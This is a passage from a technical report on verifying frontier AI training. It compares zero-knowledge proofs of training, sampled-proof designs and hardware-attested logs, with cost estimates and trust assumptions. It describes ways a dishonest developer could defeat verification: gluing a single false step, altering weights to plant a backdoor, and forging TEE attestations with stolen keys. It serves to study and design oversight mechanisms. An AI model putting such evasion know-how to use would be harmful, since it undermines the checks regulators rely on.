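The times come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide to which system is faster, but they show how quickly proving time adds up over a run. At 15 minutes a step, Kaizen would take about 33 days to prove the 3,125 steps in one pass through 50,000 images, and that is for a small image classifier. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained their models in full but only estimated the cost of proving the complete runs. The estimate was $282 for one version whose accuracy was within 1% of ordinary training.

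Some researchers avoid this computation by proving a property of the finished model. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that the trained model is close to the mathematically best one for the committed data. The amount of computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

They also chose to prove closeness to the best model because a prover that picks its own random seed could train a thousand models with different seeds and publish the one with the bias it wants, along with a valid proof of training. Proving closeness to the best model leaves little room for this. However, the method applies only to convex problems such as logistic regression, where the error forms a bowl with one lowest region. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but a verifier can still limit the choice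 of seed by requiring public randomness, which ZKAudit uses to set the order of the data.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also proves a result, but for language models. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these totals from separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic numbers.

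The title calls this a "proof of training", but the proof gives the verifier no information about the training data or the compute. It could support a cap on a model's score on agreed tests, but not a limit on compute or a ban on certain data.

### Eight years for an adapter

At 250 seconds a step, VeriLoRA would take about eight years on one GPU to prove a million steps, not counting the time to compute commitments. The commitments cover intermediate results, which change at every step, so the prover has to redo much of that work each time. Including all the commitment work brings the total to about 25 years.

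A developer could shorten the wait by using more machines. Once it has saved the weights after each step, it can prove different steps at the same time, so 1,000 GPUs would do eight years of proving in about three days. The main obstacle is the total amount of computing. VeriLoRA's timings are for one text sample per step, while large runs process thousands per step, and the computing needed rises roughly in proportion.

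The 250 seconds may also be too low. Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM, which proves only inference (the use of a finished model), on a model with 7 billion weights and an input of 2,048 tokens. It took 47.8 seconds to prove one layer, so all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. VeriLoRA took 253 seconds to prove a fine-tuning step on a model and input of the same size, although that step includes the same pass through the model and a second pass to calculate the gradient. Xia and colleagues warn against comparing absolute times between provers, but VeriLoRA's time still needs explaining, because it is about a sixth of zkLLM's for a larger computation.

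Their overhead figure is just as puzzling. They found that VeriLoRA's 250-second proof took 11,100 times as long as the same step without a proof, which implies that the plain step took about 23 milliseconds. An A100 GPU at peak speed would need about 90 milliseconds for one pass of 2,048 tokens through 7 billion weights. Either the true overhead is lower than 11,100 times, or the measured proof covered only part of the model, in which case proving a full step takes much longer than 250 seconds.

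Published estimates of the overhead range from about 1,000 times, which Xia and colleagues cite for VeriLoRA, to the 10,000 times or more that Arun and colleagues assume. Even the low estimate is too high for a frontier model. With an overhead of 1,000 times, a developer that trained a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days would need 10 million chips for another 100 days to prove the training run.

Much of the overhead comes from a mismatch with the hardware. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but a proof may need to multiply 256-bit numbers, and each of those multiplications takes many smaller operations. The witness is also far larger than the model. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because it processes the layers one at a time.

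Full training would be harder still, because all the weights change at every step. When only an adapter is trained, the prover can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse that commitment throughout. Liang and colleagues found that committing to a model takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. If that rate held for a model with 400 billion weights, one GPU would need about 15 hours to commit to the new weights after each step.

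### Faster provers, mostly for inference

Provers are improving quickly, but the most striking results are for inference. In 2024, zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-weight model, or about 0.4 seconds per token. Xia and colleagues cite a company's blog post that claims a rate of 53 tokens a second on a single H100 for proving Gemma 4 31B, a model more than twice that size. That would be about 20 times as fast per token, but no independent researchers have reviewed the claim.

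Researchers at a May 2026 workshop on verification described work that makes real-time proofs of inference for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026). The account lists evidence about training, such as the amount of compute used, as a direction for future research.

Only some of the progress on proving inference carries over to training. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so one commitment to them covers every answer. Inference can also use 8-bit integers, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that training needs more precision. Each answer can have its own proof, whereas training is a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers training substantially harder to prove, partly for this reason.

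VFT, which also proves LoRA fine-tuning, has the fastest training result in the comparison by Xia and colleagues. Its developers report proving times of 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four GPUs, so a million steps would take between six months and a year. They also report verification in less than 0.2 seconds and a way to fold the steps into one certificate. The comparison gives no model size for VFT, so it is unclear how much of its speed advantage over VeriLoRA comes from a better prover.

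Special hardware could speed up proving, but designers have mostly built it for other kinds of proof. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerator designs and found only three that had been tested on neural networks, all of them image classifiers. Speeding up one part of a prover also tends to leave the other parts as the bottleneck. In one design, part of the work ran eight times as fast, but the whole proof ran at most 1.64 times as fast.

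Xia and colleagues therefore also suggest that a developer commit to every step during training and later prove only those that the verifier picks at random. Committing to a step takes much less computation than proving it.

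## Would proving only random samples make such proofs affordable?

A detailed estimate from June 2026 suggests that proving random samples would cost well under 1% of a frontier training budget. But nobody has built the system it describes, and such a small sample can easily miss a single false step.

Peigné, of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, and Nguyen and Wang, of Sorbonne University, set out the design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). The design covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The main example is a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights in 126 layers and a training budget of $100 million.

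### From a committed plan to a proof

The prover leaves a record during training that it can't change later, and then proves the parts of it that the verifier picks.

1. Before training, the prover publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a specification. The specification lists every operation in a training step, including how the chips round, the order in which they add numbers and how the machines exchange data. The prover keeps the specification secret.
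2. During training, the chips hash six tables of intermediate results in every layer, and the prover publishes a Merkle root for each table. With 126 layers, that makes 756 roots per step. The prover links each step's roots to those of the step before.
3. A device on the network, such as a tap that the verifier owns, hashes the messages between servers. Without this outside evidence, the prover could publish a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.
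4. The verifier commits to a random number before training and reveals it once the record is complete. This number determines which steps, layers and entries the prover has to prove.
5. The prover loads its saved weights for each chosen step and repeats the step on its own chips to recover the values.
6. The prover makes a zero-knowledge proof that these values match the published roots and the network record, and that they follow from one another as the specification requires.

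Suppose a model has two layers, each on its own server, and the verifier picks one number in the first layer's output. The inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, so the result is 2 × 1.5 + 3 × (−0.5) = 1.5. The layer turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the first server sends 1.5 to the second. The proof shows that these inputs and weights belong to the committed tables, that the calculation gives 1.5, and that the tap's record has 1.5 in the expected position. The verifier sees only the hashes and the proof.

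Earlier proofs of training use fixed-point numbers because floating-point rounding takes many more constraints. Peigné and colleagues use floating-point numbers despite the extra constraints. Their proof splits each number into its sign, digits and exponent, and repeats the chip's rounding after every addition. They estimate that each multiplication and the addition after it take about 90 constraints. One entry in one of the model's large tables can need 16,384 of these multiply-adds, or about 1.5 million constraints.

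With exact arithmetic, a verifier can use Freivalds' algorithm to check a matrix product C = AB with far less work than calculating AB. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. But rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even when C is right, so the test would reject honest provers. Peigné and colleagues therefore recalculate individual entries of C. They think a shortcut that tolerates rounding could reduce the proof's main computation by a factor of 10 to 100, but nobody knows whether one exists.

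The prover runs the checks in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a given program ran correctly. Here the program is a public checker that reads the secret specification. The verifier can inspect the checker, but learns only the model's number of layers and rough size. By contrast, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné and colleagues estimate that merging the partial proofs would give a final proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop could check in milliseconds.

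### Proofs at the start, during training and against a limit

The first proof, called the genesis proof, comes before the main run. Once the prover has committed to its dataset, the verifier picks random items from it. The prover then trains for one step on those items and proves that step. It can't prepare the step in advance because it doesn't know which items the verifier will pick. This ties the secret specification to a computation that the prover's machines have done.

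The genesis proof does not show that the starting weights are random, so a prover could train a model elsewhere, commit to the result as its starting weights, and declare only the rest of the training. Shavit's rule would prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights generated from a short seed. Peigné and colleagues leave proving the origin of the starting weights to a later version.

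The prover makes step proofs for the steps the verifier picks, either during training or afterwards from saved weights. Each layer's output must have the same Merkle root as the next layer's input, and each step's new weights must follow from the old weights and the gradient. These requirements connect the starting weights to the finished model step by step, although the verifier checks only some of the steps.

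A third type of proof, which Peigné and colleagues call an ex-ante attestation, enforces limits that the prover publishes before training. For a cap on total operations, each step proof includes a counter

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ the cap.

A run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 100,000 steps uses 3.8 × 10^20 operations per step. Under a cap of 10^25, the prover could make valid proofs only up to step 26,315. The counter adds fewer than 100 constraints to each proof, which is almost nothing.

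This evidence makes a cap on compute relatively easy to check. If the model is wider than declared, its weight tables have the wrong shape. If it has extra layers, the gradients and network traffic don't match the specification. The verifier finds extra steps by comparing the number of message exchanges on the network with the number of declared steps. If the prover trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps would use items outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would find at least one such step with a probability of about 99% (1 − 0.5^7). If it added only 10% more data, the verifier would need 49 checks to reach the same probability. Peigné and colleagues put the cost of checking a compute cap at $15,000 to $25,000. The check covers only training on the machines that the verifier monitors, and it assumes that the prover declared the starting weights honestly.

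The same method can put an upper bound on the share of the dataset that a public classifier flags as banned. The prover runs the classifier on randomly chosen items inside a proof, and the verifier uses a standard statistical bound to estimate the share in the whole dataset. The prover would have to test about 23,000 items to show with 99% confidence that the true share is at most one percentage point above the sample's. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that such claims about the dataset need denser sampling than a compute cap does. A prover could also disguise banned material so that the classifier misses it.

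### What a sample can miss

Within each chosen table, the verifier picks 4,605 entries at random. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that it misses them all is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^-20. If 0.1% are wrong, it finds at least one about 99% of the time. If 0.01% are wrong, it finds at least one about 37% of the time. To bring the chance of a miss back down to 10^-20, the verifier would have to check about 460,000 entries, and the proof would take roughly 100 times as much computation.

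A cheater might be able to keep the share of wrong entries that low. If it alters one number and does the rest of the calculation correctly, only that number fails the check, because the later results are correct for their inputs, even though they differ from those of an honest run. In a model with 405 billion weights, 0.01% is about 40 million weights, and even small direct changes to weights could insert a backdoor. Peigné and colleagues leave open how small a share a cheater could usefully exploit.

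The sample is smaller for attention, the part of a layer that relates each token to the others. Chips calculate attention without storing the intermediate results in main memory, so checking an output entry requires recalculating much more. The cost estimate therefore includes only 500 samples per attention table. If 1% of the entries are wrong, there is about a 0.7% chance that the sample contains none of them.

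To catch a false step, the verifier also has to pick it. If 1% of the steps are false, the chance that 1,000 random picks miss them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the same 1,000 picks have a 1% chance of finding it. Peigné and colleagues therefore call their scheme "detection-grade" and don't claim that it rules out every false step.

A gluing attack can succeed with only one false step. In proof-of-learning, the verifier may be able to detect the attack from the jump in the weights. Here the verifier sees only hashes, which protect an honest developer's secrets but also make a large jump look the same as an ordinary update, so the verifier can't use jumps to choose which steps to check.

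### The price of the samples

The estimated cost of a proof depends on how much of a step it covers. At $2 per GPU-hour, Peigné and colleagues suggest this mix for a run of 100,000 steps:

| What the prover proves | Cost of each proof | Number of proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | About $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | About $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | About $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
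| A full step | About $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or about 0.33% of the training budget. A full-step proof would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs.

With the 10 full-step proofs in this mix, a verifier has about a 10% chance of picking a false step if 1% of the steps are false. The 4-in-100,000 chance of missing every false step assumes 1,000 full-step proofs, which would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget.

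The 10,000 small proofs help if the cheating is widespread. If every operation in 1% of the steps is false, about 100 of those proofs will check a false operation. But a step has about 2,600 large matrix multiplications across the forward and backward passes. If only one of them is false in each of those bad steps, there is about a 4% chance that any of the proofs will check a false one.

The price of a full step is also based on a batch of only 2,048 tokens. A run of this size uses about 15 trillion tokens, or 150 million per step over 100,000 steps, so a real step contains about 73,000 batches of that size. The verifier would have to sample among these too, and the estimate leaves out the cost of proving that their gradients were added together correctly. Either the full-step proof costs more than $14,000 or it covers only a small part of the step.

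The other inputs are also uncertain. Peigné and colleagues assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints a second, but acknowledge this may be optimistic. They say a multiply-add could take 50 to 150 constraints, and the GPU time needed for a proof would change in proportion.

### The cost during training

Peigné and colleagues estimate that, apart from the proofs, the developer's overhead during training would be about 2 to 10% of the budget. Most of it comes from making the chips produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a step. Training a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, they measured a slowdown of 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192.

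This is much less than the overheads of 20% or more that Srivastava et al. and Arun et al. measured, partly because the prover repeats each step on the same type of chip with the same software. Results therefore don't have to match across different types of GPU. The proof still has to copy that chip's rounding and order of additions exactly, or an honest prover will fail. Each new type of chip currently needs its own hand-built constraints.

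The test used only one way of dividing the work among chips. Frontier developers often also split individual layers across the chips in a server, and those chips must constantly add their results together. The settings that make these additions repeatable cut communication speed by 64 to 89%. Even the better setting could make each step 6 to 10% longer, though chips can do some of this communication while they calculate. Peigné and colleagues propose special software to avoid the slowdown, but they have not tested it.

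Hashing the intermediate results added another 1.6 to 3.3% in testing. Optimised software should reduce that to the target of 0.5 to 1.5%.

They consider storage negligible, but the cost depends on when the verifier reveals which steps it has picked. One copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping the weights from the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, at an estimated $50,000 a year. If the verifier waits until the end of training, the prover may need the weights from any of the 100,000 steps. Keeping them all would take 81,000 terabytes, at about $50 million a year if the cost rises in proportion.

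The prover could keep fewer checkpoints and repeat the steps in between. With a checkpoint every 100 steps and 1,000 randomly chosen steps to prove, it would have to repeat more than a third of the run. The verifier could instead reveal its picks after every 100 steps, so that the prover can delete the checkpoints it no longer needs. Peigné and colleagues also describe this version, but their calculation of the chance of missing a false step doesn't cover it.

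### Comparing the cost with earlier estimates

Peigné and colleagues describe their training overhead of 2 to 10% as roughly five orders of magnitude below the prevailing estimate. Baker and colleagues, the source of that estimate, put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the computation used for training. The comparison is misleading because the 500,000-fold figure is for proving the whole run, while the 2 to 10% is for preparing to prove samples and excludes the proofs themselves. Adding the suggested mix of proofs raises the total by only a third of a percentage point, but those proofs cover very little of the run.

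By their figures, proving a multiply-add is far more expensive than in the older estimate. At a million constraints a second and 90 constraints per multiply-add, a GPU can prove about 11,000 multiply-adds a second. An H100 training at 40% of its peak speed does about 200 trillion a second. Proving is therefore about 18 billion times slower than training, and the $326,000 mix would cover roughly one in every three trillion multiply-adds in the run.

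A tiny sample can still reveal widespread cheating. But the saving comes entirely from sampling, which would make older kinds of proof affordable too. If proving a computation costs 500,000 times as much as running it, a developer could prove one part in 50 million of its training run for 1% of the training cost. The new method's advantage is that the developer doesn't have to train in fixed-point arithmetic.

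Proving every step would remove the risk of skipping a false one, but a few false entries within a step could still go undetected. Proving 100,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training.

### Training that the design does not cover

Peigné and colleagues chose "dense" pre-training, in which every weight is used for every token, because it is the simplest case. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. The data determines which parts, so the specification can't list the operations in advance. The prover would have to commit to each routing choice and prove that it was computed correctly.

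The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data. Peigné and colleagues suggest committing to the random seed behind each attempt, so the prover can reproduce the attempt and prove it came from the committed model. They would start with mathematics and coding tasks that a fixed rule can score, because if a model gives the rewards, the prover also has to account for that model's training.

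The design assumes that the verifier can observe every link between servers. This may not hold for a run spread over several data centres, because different parties may control parts of the long-distance network. Even within one data centre, a tap can't capture the traffic between chips in the same server. If the developer splits layers across those chips, the verifier has no outside record of the messages between them.

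The traffic a tap can capture is also hard to use. To compare it with the prover's hashes, the verifier has to know which bytes on the wire correspond to which numbers in the model. This depends on the settings of Nvidia's communication software, which has no stable public format. The tap would also have to hash at least 400 gigabits a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers how to collect such evidence, but not how to check whether the declared work follows the rules.

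Hardware faults also complicate the checks. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, perhaps once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such errors, and an honest prover would fail if the verifier sampled a step containing one. If the verifier excuses these failures, a cheater can pass off deliberate changes as faults.

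### Proving backpropagation

Peigné and colleagues consider backpropagation the riskiest part of their plan. This calculation works back through the model's layers to find the gradient. They write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights, and that a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force them to redesign the protocol.

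Taken literally, that claim is wrong. Kaizen proved training steps, including the backward pass, for an image classifier with 10 million weights, and ZKAudit did the same for one with 3.5 million. A system called zkDL proves an update on 64 items for a network with 10 million weights in under a second, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*.

The list of open problems gives a more detailed and narrower version of the claim. The required proof would cover backpropagation through a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in floating point and with gradients that match the GPU's exactly. The earlier systems use fixed-point arithmetic, and ZKAudit's and zkDL's results are for other types of network. VeriLoRA handles language models, but it trains only an adapter and also uses fixed point. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025)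 likewise restricts which weights change, and guarantees the result only within an approximation tolerance.

The backward pass consists mostly of the same multiplications and additions as the forward pass, which is some reason to expect it to work, but nobody has tested a complete forward and backward pass in a zero-knowledge virtual machine. Success with a million-weight model would show that the method works, but not how much computation it would need at full scale, since Llama 3.1 405B is about 400,000 times larger.

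Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, around mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Their estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems, including backpropagation, repeatable attention software and the matching of network traffic to the model's numbers.

A grant listed in Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) supports one of the design's three authors in continuing the work as a postdoc, at about $8,000 a month for up to a year. The first aim is to prove limits on pre-training compute, while a separate team builds prototypes. The applicant says that if the project fails, the most likely reason is that every protocol found either costs too much or can be defeated by a cheater.

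MIRI also samples records that the prover has already committed to, but its tentative first choice is to repeat the computation in a sealed environment. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature.

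## What does a hardware-attested log certify, and whom must one trust?

A hardware-attested log can cover every step of a run, which sampled proofs can't, and current measurements suggest it would make training 10 to 50% slower, rather than thousands of times slower. But the verifier has to trust more people. Anyone can check the mathematics of a zero-knowledge proof, while an attested log depends on a secret key inside a chip that another company designed and the prover keeps in its building.

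The trusted execution environment (TEE) that would produce such a log is already on the market. Chipmakers call the technology confidential computing and sell it mainly to companies that process sensitive data on rented machines and want to hide that data from the machines' owner.

### One attestation, step by step

Attestation relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In a server with an Intel processor (CPU) and an Nvidia GPU, it works like this:

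1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, a fixed part of the chip, called the root of trust, checks that the firmware (the chip's built-in software) carries Nvidia's signature. The chip refuses to run any other firmware, and the hardware prevents changes to it until the next restart. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe this process, known as secure boot.
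3. The CPU sets up a confidential virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts with a key that the machine's owner never receives. It hashes the software as it loads. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running such machines in large groups, the resulting measurement covers everything from the firmware and operating system to the program itself.
4. The CPU and the GPU each sign a report with their measurements and a random number that the verifier has just sent. The random number prevents the prover from reusing an old report.
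5. The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

The verifier can get the expected value for a public program by building it from source and hashing the result. A match shows that the prover loaded this program unchanged, but the verifier still has to read the source code to find out what the program does.

### From a report to a log

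The report describes a machine when it starts. To cover the weeks that follow, the program can create its own signing key inside the TEE and put the public half in the report. The verifier then knows that anything signed with this key comes from that program. At regular intervals the program writes an entry eₜ, calculates

cₜ = H(eₜ, cₜ₋₁),

and signs the result. H is a hash function, and cₜ₋₁ is the value for the previous entry.

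Suppose the log of a 100,000-step run has an entry for every 100 steps, so entry 412 covers steps 41,101 to 41,200. If the prover edits that entry later, c₄₁₂ and the 588 values after it change, and none of them match their signatures. The prover could still delete the last entries, or restore the machine to an earlier state and continue differently. To prevent this, the prover has to send the verifier each signed value as soon as the program produces it.

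Four values in each entry would cover most claims about a declared run:

| Value in the entry | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|
| Hash of the training code | Whether the run used the declared procedure |
| Hash of the data | Whether the batches came from the committed dataset |
| Number of steps | The total compute, given the operations per step |
| Hash of the weights | Whether a model that the verifier sees later came from this run |

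Nobody has to repeat the training, so rounding differences don't matter. The log can also cover reinforcement learning, which committed seeds and the current design for sampled proofs can't. The program hashes the model's attempts as the model produces them.

The log's entries are only as reliable as the program that writes them, and developers keep their training code secret. A public logging program could load the private code and record its hash, but it would also have to determine independently what that code is doing. Otherwise the private code could report 100 steps while running 200, or present a harmless file as its training data. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to verify, given trustworthy system software, what the workload's code does and where its model and data are, even if the developer has disguised them. They think logs from the chips could eventually leave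 the smallest margin of error of any method they consider.

Counting operations in hardware would help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 already has counters for this, but that Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Confidential mode also restricts the tools a logger might use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that this mode disables detailed profiling and precise timers because their measurements could leak secrets.

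### What Nvidia's chips support

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. One mode protects a single GPU. Nvidia says another mode protects all eight GPUs and four switches in a server and measures the configuration of both, but according to its release notes, this mode doesn't encrypt traffic between the GPUs. Confidential computing normally assumes that somebody with access to the machine can read or change any data that leaves a chip, so the unencrypted traffic leaves a gap in the evidence. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, close this gap by encrypting the links between up to eight GPUs.

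Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed in confidential mode. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between chips. The GPU can't read the CPU's encrypted memory directly, so everything passes through a shared staging area in encrypted form. In tests by Asad and Grunseid, sending the GPU one command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 microseconds outside it.

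Two teams measured the effect on training. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, give their results as lost throughput, converted here into extra time for the same work:

| Measured by | Training | Chips | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% |
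| Asad and Grunseid | Mixture of experts, 43 billion weights | 8 B200s | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200s | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, adapter only | 8 H200s | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300s | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, adapter only | 8 B300s | 42% |

Training an adapter takes less calculation per step but nearly as much coordination, so the slowdown is proportionally larger. Both teams work for confidential-computing companies, and Verma and Drean ran each training configuration only once per mode. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay per message on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt that traffic. They suspect a fixed setup delay in Nvidia's firmware. If they are right, better firmware might remove much of the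 slowdown.

These figures are far below the cost of proving a whole run, but an extra 13% of chip time on a $100 million run still costs about $13 million. Peigné and colleagues estimate that sampled proofs would add roughly 2 to 10%.

The performance loss can be much smaller for inference. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1 to 3% on Blackwell with carefully adapted software, but 30 to 40% with some standard configurations. On a single H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that throughput fell by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another.

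### Do the limits on large models still hold?

All of these tests used a single server or a single GPU. A run on 10,000 chips needs 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, and the network between them is a bigger problem. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they normally can. Data must instead go through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU. A 400-gigabit network link can carry 50 gigabytes a second. They didn't measure the effect on training across servers. TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices to a TEE, would remove the need to go through the CPUs, but the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must support it.

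In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* described current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale training and for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Eight B200 chips, with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, have about 1.5 terabytes in total, which is too little to hold such weights.

Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, changes that figure. It links 72 GPUs in one rack, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). That totals about 20.7 terabytes. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia describes the result as a rack-scale trusted execution environment. If it works as Nvidia describes, a model with several terabytes of weights could run inside one protected system, which would remove that part of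 the limit.

The part about training still holds. Tom's Hardware lists a peak training speed of 35 × 10^15 operations a second for each Rubin GPU, using 4-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, one rack would need about 14 months for the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. A frontier run therefore needs many racks that can verify one another. At a conference in June 2026, two Nvidia engineers presented a version of confidential computing for several machines (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). The problems they listed include inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards. They also included binding separate components into one trusted system, so that an attacker can't pass on a report from a different machine or swap in another component. A training log for thousands of chips would depend on solving this last problem. Otherwise, a prover could present valid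 reports from some machines while training on others.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

Every signature in the log leads back to a company. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large generative models on Intel CPUs and H100s, assumes that both manufacturers' hardware works as described. A verifier that makes the same assumption is trusting several parties at once:

| Party | What it controls | What it could do if dishonest |
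|---|---|---|
| Designer | The chip's circuits | Include a hidden way to read the secret key |
| Manufacturer | The physical chip | Alter the circuits or copy keys during production |
| Key holder | The certificates for genuine chips | Certify a key that isn't inside any chip |
| Firmware author | The code that secure boot accepts | Release signed firmware that reports false measurements |

The verifier has to trust Nvidia, which designs the GPUs, writes and signs their firmware, and certifies their keys, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the Rubin chips. If the server has an Intel or AMD processor, the verifier has to trust that company too. Vera Rubin uses Nvidia's own CPU, so the verifier has to trust fewer companies but depends more on Nvidia.

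A domestic regulator may be willing to trust Nvidia, because Nvidia gains little from helping one customer lie about a training run and would risk a great deal by doing so. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that designs its own AI chips, because it would be vouching for itself.

Trust in the hardware also fails between rival states. If an American developer presents a log signed by American chips, a Chinese inspector has to consider that the US government could have pressed the manufacturer to certify a false key. A Chinese developer using American chips could satisfy an American inspector, but would have to worry that anyone who can bypass the chips' protections can also read its model's weights. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention a long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately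 weakened two American encryption standards. They add that such weaknesses might be even harder to spot in physical defences, because the science of designing them is less established.

### Forged attestations

The hardware is designed to keep the key out of reach of the machine's owner, so that the verifier doesn't have to trust the owner. In 2025, the WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks showed that an owner with physical access can sometimes reach the key.

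TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on recent server processors from both Intel and AMD. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that counted as trusted. Nvidia's confidential computing depends on trust in the CPU, so the stolen keys also undermined the GPU's attestation. The researchers could run AI workloads unprotected while the attestation showed them as protected. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek.

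A prover with a stolen key could sign training log entries for a run that never took place. The signatures would be valid, so the verifier couldn't tell these entries from real ones.

The vendors do not plan to fix this. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's technology is still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. The notice lists the Xeon 6 family, which includes the CPU in Asad and Grunseid's test server, among the platforms the research covers. SC Media reports that AMD doesn't intend to issue mitigations either. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix would require changing the encryption hardware inside the CPU, which a software update can't do.

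Intel's position is reasonable for the customers it has in mind, such as a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company. The bank worries about hackers and dishonest administrators, and guards at the data centre make it hard for anyone to attach equipment to a server. *TEE Anchor* builds on this protection with a scheme in which an organisation endorses machines. When training is being verified, however, the organisation that guards the data centre may be the prover, which has a reason to cheat, and its guards would not stop it from attaching equipment to its own servers.

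Physical attacks are therefore a much more serious problem for verification than for ordinary confidential computing. A company might not risk its reputation and a fine to forge a log, particularly if many employees would have to know. A state has fewer such worries and can easily afford to spend $1,000 on an attack. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations generated inside such an adversary's own data centre are probably insufficient by themselves, and that measurements from outside, such as power use, are likely to be harder to manipulate in some ways.

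### Enclosures and purpose-built devices

One remedy is to put existing servers in enclosures that detect tampering. Ansari argues for making tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, because making it impossible is unrealistic. If an inspector finds a broken seal, the log can't be relied on for the period since the last successful inspection, and the prover has to explain the break. This works only if the prover can't open the enclosure and restore it unnoticed. Baker and colleagues still list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures as an open task.

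Another approach is to design a device for verification from the start. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a protective enclosure. This "guarantee processor" monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip, so it can count operations or compare the chip's memory with a declared workload. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, the enclosure may destroy the chip if it detects tampering.

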